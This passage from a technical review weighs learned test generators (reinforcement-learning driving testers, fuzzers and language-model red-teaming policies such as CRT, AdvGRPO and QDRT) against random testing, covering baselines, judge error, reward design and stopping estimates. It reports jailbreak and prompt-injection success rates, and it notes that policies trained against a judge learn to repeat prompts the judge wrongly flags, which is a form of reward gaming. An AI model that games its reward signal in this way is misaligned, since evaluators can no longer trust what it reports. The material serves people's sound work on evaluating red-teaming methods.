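The formula may be one reason why the novelty score doesn't work. Probability densities, unlike probabilities, can be greater than 1, and the formula multiplies one ratio for every step. If each ratio is 2, a run of 300 states gets a factor of $2^{299}$, or about $10^{90}$. If each is 0.5, the factor is about $10^{-90}$. Mazouni and colleagues did observe that most scores were close to zero or infinite, and that raising the threshold for novelty from 0.01 to 1 made little difference. The score therefore sorts runs into roughly two groups and doesn't separate slightly unusual runs from very unusual ones. Unfamiliar runs also aren't necessarily near a failure, and adding them to the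 pool leaves fewer tests for the situations that are.

Kang and colleagues used an updated version of MDPFuzz because of this replication, but they don't say whether it still computes the novelty score. Its speed suggests that it doesn't. On BipedalWalker, their MDPFuzz took only 24% longer per test than random testing, whereas computing the score more than doubled the running time in the replication. If so, the fuzzer that found the most crashes had no novelty term, which would also fit the low variety of its crashes on CARLA.

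Guidance didn't help on the seventh task, Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft. The agent fails in only about 0.5% of situations, so random testing would find about 25 failures in 5,000 tests, and neither fuzzer did better. Mazouni and colleagues mapped the failures with 4 million evenly spaced tests and found that they cluster in certain regions. A search that builds on earlier results should benefit from such clusters, but the researchers could not fully explain why these fuzzers didn't.

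### Training the tester by reinforcement learning

Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2023), in *Many-objective reinforcement learning for online testing of DNN-enabled systems*, used reinforcement learning to train a tester, MORLOT. It changes the traffic while the target is driving, so each test consists of a starting situation and a sequence of actions. The target was TransFuser, then the top-ranked driving system on CARLA's public leaderboard.

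At each step, MORLOT makes one of 17 small changes to the car in front, a pedestrian or the weather. The aim is to make the driving system being tested break six requirements, such as staying in lane and not hitting the pedestrian. For collisions, the reward is one divided by the distance to the object, or 1,000,000 on impact. MORLOT uses Q-learning with a separate table of action values for each requirement. It chooses each action from the table for the unbroken requirement that had the highest reward at the previous step. Ul Haq and colleagues reported that MORLOT clearly beat a baseline that picks actions at random.

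Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), with 20 four-hour runs on each of three routes, and found that the result depended on a setting in the published code. The default suits MORLOT, but it makes the random baseline rely on the distance between the centres of two objects, which can be above zero even when the objects touch. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

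| Route | MORLOT | Random, default setting | Random, correct setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

The random baseline recorded no collisions with the car in front on any route under the default setting, but 9.2 per run on the left turn under the correct one. The original paper's reported advantage over random testing disappears when both methods are measured the same way. Its results match those from the default setting, so the advantage probably came from uncounted collisions.

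MORLOT had little chance to learn, because its tables treat every combination of 19 continuous values as a separate state. Nothing learned about a car at 10.01 metres applies to one at 10.02 metres. The tables grew almost in step with the number of actions, so MORLOT hardly ever encountered the same state twice. It also wasted time on the requirement not to hit static objects such as traffic signs. The target never hit one, but driving near them earned high rewards, so MORLOT kept working on this requirement once it had broken the easy ones.

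### A different algorithm and one requirement at a time

Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the tables with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. They kept the reward formula but trained the tester on one requirement at a time. With a single requirement, the tables still did no better than random actions, so narrowing the reward wasn't enough by itself.

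The next table compares DQN with random actions. "Unclear" means the difference was not statistically significant, and the number in brackets is the average number of violations that random actions found per run in the replication.

| Failure | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the car in front | Better (1.50) | Worse (9.20) | Better (0.45) |
| Leaving the lane | Unclear (0.20) | Unclear (4.90) | Unclear (0.00) |
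| Hitting the pedestrian | Worse (3.85) | Unclear (1.25) | Worse (3.10) |

DQN was significantly better in two cases and significantly worse in three, so the abstract's claim that it "outperforms random search" is generous. But in all five cases where random actions averaged 1.5 violations or fewer, DQN found more on average, though some differences were tiny, such as two violations in 20 runs against none. Giamattei and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is most promising where failures are hard to find by chance. Zymet and colleagues made a similar argument about well-defended language models. Rare failures don't guarantee an advantage for guided search, as Lunar Lander shows, though the fuzzers there weren't trained policies.

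On the left turn, the reward also led DQN to steer the car in front back towards the target, which brought the two closer but caused fewer collisions than random actions did. A collision gave a reward of 1,000,000, but DQN discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a collision 150 steps away was worth only $10^6\times 0.9^{150}\approx 0.14$. Staying 5 metres from the target gave 0.2 per step, which adds up to 2 after discounting, so the tester gained more from staying close until a collision was fairly near in time.

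Giamattei and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, rewarding the probability of a collision instead of closeness, describing the cars by their relative positions, and giving the tester larger actions such as changing lane. None of these changes would reward variety, though the recorded collisions suggest that variety matters. On all three routes, most collisions with the car in front happened because that car had hit an obstacle and stopped with its rear in the target's lane. DQN roughly doubled the number of collisions on two routes, largely by learning to cause this one situation. It is also unclear how many of these collisions a better driver could have avoided, because they weren't checked with a second agent.

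## What the cases share, and how to compare a learned search with random testing

The table compares nine searches from the eight cases. The goal-based policy is the one OpenAI trained on a list of goals, and its figures are for prompt injection. The figures for curiosity-driven red-teaming (CRT) come from the DiveR-CT experiments.

| Search | Reward | What counts as redundant | Coverage or variety measure | Random baseline | Result |
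|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CovRL-Fuzz | Valid programs, more for rare code | Running code that many seeds reach | Code reached | Random token edits with coverage guidance | 17% to 86% more code, 13 bugs against 4 |
| AdvGRPO | Judge's score for relevance, harm and detail | Nothing | Distance between prompts | The model before training | 79% success against 23% |
| CRT | Probability of toxicity, plus novelty | Wording or meaning close to earlier prompts | Distance between prompts | Untrained generator | 87% success against 0.1% |
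| Goal-based policy | Probability that the goal was met, times other terms | Style close to an earlier attempt at the same goal | Distance between prompts | Untrained generator with the same goals | 35% success against 2%, similar variety |
| Active Attacks | Judge's score on a patched target | Whatever the patched target refuses | Harm categories, resistance of tuned targets | Untrained generator shown examples | Tuned targets resist 99.7% of attacks against 52% |
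| QDRT | Probability of harm in the requested cell | Nothing in the reward | Share of 154 cells | None (nearest: fine-tuning without reinforcement learning) | 96% to 98% of cells against 75% to 83% |
| AIC bandit | 1 if the judge flags a violation | An exact combination that has worked | Distinct successful requests | Random combination | 25% to 53% more distinct requests when exploratory |
| MDPFuzz (no trained policy) | Situations in which the agent does worse | Familiar runs, in the original version | Clusters of crashes | Random situations | 2% to 85% more crashes, less varied in CARLA |
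| DQN driving tester | Closeness to breaking one requirement | Nothing | None | Random actions | Better in 2 of 9 comparisons, worse in 3 |

The largest gains come from comparisons with weak baselines. CRT's success rate is hundreds of times that of an untrained GPT-2. Even the exploitative bandit succeeded only 2.2 to 5.1 times as often as random combination, which is a stronger baseline. The DQN tester had no consistent advantage over random actions. The targets and measures also differ, so this pattern is only rough, but it is a reason to check the baseline before the size of the gain.

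The searches also differ in whether a repeated failure earns less reward than a new one. AdvGRPO, QDRT and the DQN tester reward both equally, and the bandit's rule against repeats almost never applies. Variety in these four searches has to come from elsewhere, such as the list of requests or the grid.

### Few rewards grade severity

None of the nine rewards is a proper severity score. CRT, the goal-based policy, Active Attacks and QDRT use a judge's confidence instead, and the bandit uses a yes-or-no judgment. Only AdvGRPO's reward includes a grade for harm, and Bullwinkel and colleagues add it to a grade for detail. An on-topic answer with full marks for harm and 2 out of 10 for detail scores 0.60. An on-topic answer with 3 out of 10 for harm and full marks for detail scores 0.65, so the policy would learn to prefer the less harmful answer.

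Training harder against a judge doesn't solve this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that adversarial attacks did not consistently make a model's outputs more harmful.

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a finer-grained reward. Each target has its own scorer, which returns a compliance score $c$ between 0 and 1. Lower scores mean a more successful attack, and anything below 0.25 counts as a full break. The reward is $1-c$. If four attacks on the same goal have compliance scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, none is a full break, so a yes-or-no reward would give the policy nothing to learn from. The graded rewards are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which GRPO's formula would turn into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The method also removes duplicates before computing advantages, so a policy can't reinforce an attack just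 by repeating it. However, the score measures only how close an attack came to succeeding, not how much damage a success would do.

The seven-level scale of Owiredu-Ashley does grade damage, and a fixed program can compute it from the agent's recorded actions and the attacker's stated goal. Owiredu-Ashley also had three language models grade the same episodes from a neutral account of what happened. The scale is meant for measuring results, not for training. Its levels only give an order, so using it as a reward would require deciding how much worse each level is than the one below. If the reward is the level number, a policy that always reaches L3 earns 3, while one that reaches L6 40% of the time and otherwise L0 averages 2.4, so training would favour the first. If each level is worth twice the one below, starting from 1 at L0, they average 8 and 26.2, and training would favour the second.

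### Counting the training tests

A trained policy has usually run thousands of tests before its evaluation begins. Say a policy succeeds 30% of the time after 20,000 training tests that the comparison leaves out, and random testing succeeds 10% of the time. Counting every test, the policy catches up when

$$0.3\,(N-20{,}000)=0.1\,N,$$

which gives $N=30{,}000$. At that point both searches have found 3,000 failures, the policy in its last 10,000 tests and random testing over all 30,000. With a smaller budget, random testing finds more, although the policy's success rate is three times as high.

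In general, a policy that succeeds at rate $p_L$ after $T$ training tests catches up with random testing at rate $p_R$ after a total of $Tp_L/(p_L-p_R)$ tests, including training. This total rises sharply as the gap between the two rates shrinks. With the same 20,000 training tests and a random success rate of 10%, a policy that succeeds 15% of the time catches up after 60,000 tests, and one that succeeds 11% of the time catches up after 220,000.

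This calculation ignores failures found during training. If the policy averaged a 15% success rate over its 20,000 training tests and the testers kept the failures it found, it would have 3,000 failures when training ended, against 2,000 for random testing. A fair comparison therefore counts both the training tests and the failures they found. Reusing the policy would also help. If it served five similar targets and kept its 30% success rate on each, each target's share of the training would be 4,000 tests and the break-even point would fall to 6,000 tests per target.

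Testers usually want distinct failures. The same calculation works for these, but the rates at which the methods find them change during the run. A policy that has narrowed to a few kinds of input may keep succeeding 30% of the time while finding almost no new failures.

### When cheap random tests win

Learned searches can also take more time per test. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) calculate how much more time a search can take per test before random testing becomes more efficient, extending an argument from *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014). They divide the possible inputs into $k$ groups. Either every input in a group reveals the same error or none reveals an error, and the tester doesn't know in advance which groups contain errors. They also assume that running the same input twice gives the same result.

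Random testing draws inputs uniformly, takes one unit of time per input, and may hit the same group many times. Böhme and Paul compare it with an ideal systematic tester, which picks exactly one input from each group but takes $c$ units of time per test. No real tester is this good, because nobody knows the groups beforehand. They chose an ideal tester so that any limit on how long it can spend per test and still be more efficient than random testing applies even more strongly to real ones.

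The first goal they consider is confidence: testing until a share $x$ of all inputs lies in groups that the tester has tried. The systematic tester is expected to reach this after $xck$ units of time. For random testing, a group holding a share $p$ of the inputs is still untried after $n$ tests with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-np}$. The expected share of inputs in untried groups is therefore at most

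$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i e^{-np_i}\le\frac{k}{en},$$

because $pe^{-np}$ is never larger than $1/(en)$, whatever the group's size. Random testing therefore reaches $x$ within $k/(e(1-x))$ tests. Setting the two times equal gives the highest cost at which the systematic tester could still be faster:

$$c=\frac{1}{e\,x(1-x)}.$$

For 90% confidence, this is about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test has to take less than 41 milliseconds.

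The actual limit can be lower. With 100 groups of equal size, random testing needs about 230 tests to reach 90% confidence, and the systematic tester needs 90. The systematic tester therefore loses its advantage once each of its tests takes more than about 2.6 times as long as a random test. At 99% confidence, the general limit rises to about 37 times, because random testing repeats groups more and more often.

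Their second goal is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time $\hat n$. The limit is then

$$c=\frac{\hat n}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{1-(1-q_{\min})^{\hat n}},$$

where $q_{\min}$ is the share of inputs in the smallest group with an error. Take 1,000 groups and a budget of 10,000 units. If the smallest such group holds one input in 1,000, random testing will almost certainly hit it, and a systematic test can cost at most 10 times as much. If the group holds one input in a million, the limit is about 1,000. Rare failures can therefore justify a much more expensive search, provided that the search can actually reach them.

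Böhme and Paul also propose starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones once the systematic tests are expected to find more per unit of time. In 24,000 simulations, this hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, or outperformed it.

The argument applies only partly to learned searches. A red-team policy repeats itself, so to match random testing it has to be faster per test than an ideal systematic tester would. But choosing a test often takes little time compared with running it. This was true of the AIC bandit and of the fuzzers in the CARLA driving simulator, but the walking robot's tests are so quick that the time spent choosing them matters.

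Two of the assumptions also fail for language models. First, the same prompt can get a harmful response once and a refusal the next time. Second, chatbots aren't tested with uniformly random strings, so the size of a group has to mean how often the random baseline produces prompts of that kind. A better generator makes some groups larger, and random testing more efficient, without any training on the target.

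### Runs, starting inputs and duration

Equal budgets don't make a comparison fair if the results depend on luck. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 papers on new fuzzers and found problems in every evaluation. They then used more than 50,000 CPU hours to compare AFL with AFLFast, a fuzzer derived from it, and see whether those problems could change a conclusion.

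Comparing single runs of two fuzzers can rank them wrongly. On a program called nm, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800, but over 30 runs the medians were 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast. Nearly three-fifths of the papers reviewed seemed to have compared single runs.

The starting files mattered as much. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs in nm when it started from an empty file, but 24 when it started from a small set of valid files. AFL found 23 from the same valid files. Run length could also reverse the result. With valid starting files, AFL was significantly ahead of AFLFast on nm after 6 hours and behind after 24. Klees and colleagues recommend repeated runs with a statistical test, several sets of starting inputs, and runs of at least 24 hours.

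*SoK* (2024), a later review, restates this advice and names the Mann–Whitney U test as a suitable test. It ranks all the runs from both methods together and gives the probability of a ranking at least as lopsided if the methods were equally good. With three runs each, the two methods' runs can be interleaved in 20 ways. Even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 10%, so the result can't meet the usual 5% standard. With five runs each, the lowest possible value is 0.8%. Many of the language-model experiments, including those on CRT, DiveR-CT and the goal-based policy, used three runs. That can be enough to show a very large effect, such as the gap between 0.1% and 87%, but it's a weak basis for ranking two trained methods that differ by a few points.

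For red-teaming, the starting inputs are the example prompts, goals and tactics each method receives. A trained policy may beat its baseline only because it started from better prompts. Reporting results at several budgets also helps, because a learned method can lose some of its early lead, as ChatFuzz did, or start slowly and overtake its baseline later.

### Whether coverage predicts bugs

Researchers often compare fuzzers by coverage because bugs are rare. Counting crashes is a poor substitute for counting bugs. Klees and colleagues applied every later patch to one program and checked which crashing inputs each patch fixed. AFL's coverage-based method labelled 57,142 of these inputs "unique", but nine patches fixed them all. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes than AFL but was only slightly more likely to find more real bugs in a given run.

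Grouping crashes by their chain of function calls worked better but still counted the average bug about 46 times. About 16% of the groups for one bug also contained crashes from another, so removing "duplicates" could discard the only evidence of a distinct bug.

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested whether coverage can substitute for bugs found when comparing fuzzers. They ran 10 fuzzers on 24 programs, 20 times each for 23 hours, and reduced 341,595 bug reports to 235 bugs, doing the last step by hand. Coverage and bugs found had an average correlation of 0.91, but the fuzzers' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of only about 0.50. Even when two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with higher coverage found fewer bugs on some programs, usually 10% to 20% of them.

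Both results can be true because the first correlation is measured within each fuzzer's run over time. Coverage and the number of bugs found can only rise during a run, so they rise together. That doesn't mean the fuzzer with more coverage has found more bugs. *UNIFUZZ* (2020), which ran each fuzzer 30 times, found a weaker relationship, with most correlations between line coverage and unique bugs below 0.60.

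*In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that bug counts partly caused the disagreement. The study split a set of test programs randomly in half, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. It used the 2022 data from Google's FuzzBench platform and new runs on Magma, a collection of programs with known bugs.

| Ranking on one half → ranking on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
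|---|---|---|
| Coverage → coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs → bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage → bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage on one half of the programs predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts did. A fuzzer can do well on some programs and badly on others, so its rank by bugs depends heavily on which programs are in each half. On Magma, which was designed to compare fuzzers by the bugs they find, coverage and bug counts predicted the ranking about equally well. Coverage is therefore a more useful measure than the 2022 result suggests, but with a correlation of 0.6, the fuzzer with the most coverage could easily be second or third at finding bugs.

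When Madadi and colleagues compared bug rankings from only two FuzzBench programs, the average agreement was 0.07, close to chance. Red-teaming papers often test one to three models. Failures are more common in these models than bugs are in mature software, so rankings may be more stable, but a ranking from a single target still deserves little confidence.

None of this shows that embedding distance or a count of harm categories predicts how many weaknesses a red team has found. Unlike code coverage, these measures have not been compared with years of bug data or anything similar. It is also risky to evaluate a policy with the quantity it was trained to increase, as the original CRT experiments did, because any trick that earns the reward will also raise the score. Evaluators can instead have people label a sample of failures, or count how many separate fixes the failures require, as Klees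 and colleagues did with patches. The experiments that fine-tuned a target on one method's prompts and attacked it with another's move towards this kind of evaluation.

### When the judge is wrong

Success rates also depend on the judge used to decide whether an attack succeeded. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. Under a rule-based judge, one jailbreak succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but under a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) similarly concludes that reported success can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

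*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a combination of three automated evaluators with human labels on 600 responses, and the two agreed 89.0% of the time. The combination missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks (a third of those in biology) and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses.

The effect of a 2.3% false-positive rate depends on how often attacks really succeed. The table applies the same error rates to two invented searches of 1,000 tests each.

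| True success rate | Real successes flagged | False alarms | Measured success rate | Share of flagged tests that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 23 | 3.0% | 25% |
| 40% | 306 | 14 | 31.9% | 96% |

The second search succeeds 40 times as often as the first, but its measured success rate is only about 10 times as high. If the first is the random baseline, judge error understates the trained policy's advantage. Three-quarters of the baseline's recorded failures are also false positives, which matters if anyone uses them to judge the baseline's variety.

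If both error rates are known, a simple correction recovers the true rate. With a measured rate $m$, a false-positive rate $f$ and a false-negative rate $g$, it is

$$\frac{m-f}{1-f-g}.$$

For the first search, this gives $(0.0304-0.023)/0.741$, or 1%.

The correction fails if the error rates differ between the two searches, and training makes this likely. A policy rewarded by a judge will find and repeat prompts whose harmless responses the judge wrongly flags. Its false-positive rate could then be far above 2.3% while the random baseline's stays the same, which would exaggerate the benefit of training. A fair comparison needs a second judge not used in training, and people should check a sample of successes from each search separately. The second judge should also work differently from the first, because two similar classifiers may make the same mistakes.

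*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) shows how many choices go into a judge. Five of the six evaluators it compares rely on a language model. The researchers gave all five the same model, and they picked an uncensored one because others may refuse to read harmful text. They also chose to count "partially successful" as a success. Changing any of these choices could change a success rate even if the attacks stayed the same.

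Repeated attempts make false positives much more damaging. Many evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of its samples, so a single false positive among 150 attempts would make the attack count as a success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, best-of-N, which draws many samples, had the highest reported success rate. It came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that were correct.

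### Estimating how many kinds remain

A comparison at a fixed budget doesn't show whether more testing would find anything new. For random testing, a simple method can estimate this. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work on the Enigma cipher machine. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing by treating each new behaviour as a newly discovered species.

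If $f_1$ is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once in $n$ tests, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test shows a new kind is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If 12 kinds have appeared once each in 1,000 tests, the estimated chance that the next test shows a new kind is 1.2%. Exactly 12 of the tests show a kind that the other 999 don't, and if the next test comes from the same source, it should show a new kind about as often. The number of kinds seen 50 times doesn't affect the estimate, because each would still appear in 49 tests if one were removed.

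The estimate is the chance that the next test finds a new kind, so it doesn't directly give the number of kinds left. A hundred unseen kinds that each turn up once in a million tests would add only 0.01 percentage points to that chance. The estimate also depends on correct labels. With 1,000 tests, 12 false alarms, each in its own category, would produce the whole 1.2%.

A single test can reveal several new things at once, which can distort the usual estimate in program fuzzing. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth test takes a long, unfamiliar path through a program. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 tests gives an estimate of 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Their method, which builds on an earlier estimator by Ma and Chao, instead counts the tests that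 contain something seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. In their experiments, the method's median error was a fifth of the usual estimate's. A red team that labels each failure by category, style and tactic should count tests in the same way.

The estimate also assumes that every test is an independent draw from the same distribution. A policy that learns breaks this assumption, and the error can go in either direction:

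- A policy that has narrowed repeats its finds. If it has produced each of its five known kinds at least twice, then $f_1=0$ and the estimate is 0%, however many kinds a different search would find.
- A policy with a perfect redundancy penalty never repeats a kind. If the target has 50 kinds of failure and the policy finds each of them once in 1,000 tests, the estimate is 5% when nothing is left to find.

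Coverage-guided fuzzers have a milder form of this problem. Because they build on inputs that reached new code, the chance of finding a given error rises during the run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and propose two new classes of estimator to deal with it. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), their work showed that existing methods substantially underestimate the remaining risk. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) addresses the related problem of predicting how fast coverage will grow later in a run, so that testers can stop when growth falls below a chosen rate, such as 10 new branches per 15 minutes.

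Another proposal is to wait until the feedback no longer helps much. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test a rule that treats estimates as reliable once the number of elements seen once equals the number seen twice. With 1,000 equally likely elements, random testing would reach this point after about 2,000 tests, with roughly 271 elements seen once, 271 seen twice and 135 not seen at all. From then on, the number seen once is an upper limit on the number unseen. Real elements are far from equally likely, so the rule may not hold. Attanayake and colleagues will compare a coverage-guided fuzzer with one that ignores coverage, and will also use artificial programs in which every reachable element is known. They have published the plan but no results.

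These methods address fuzzers that use coverage feedback, and a policy whose weights change may be harder to model. A simple alternative is to stop training, draw a fresh set of tests from the frozen policy, and apply the Good–Turing estimate to those tests alone. This keeps the test distribution fixed, but the estimate covers only what this policy would find next. Running the random baseline too, and separately estimating its chance of finding a new kind of failure, would show whether random testing can still find new failures when the policy no longer does.
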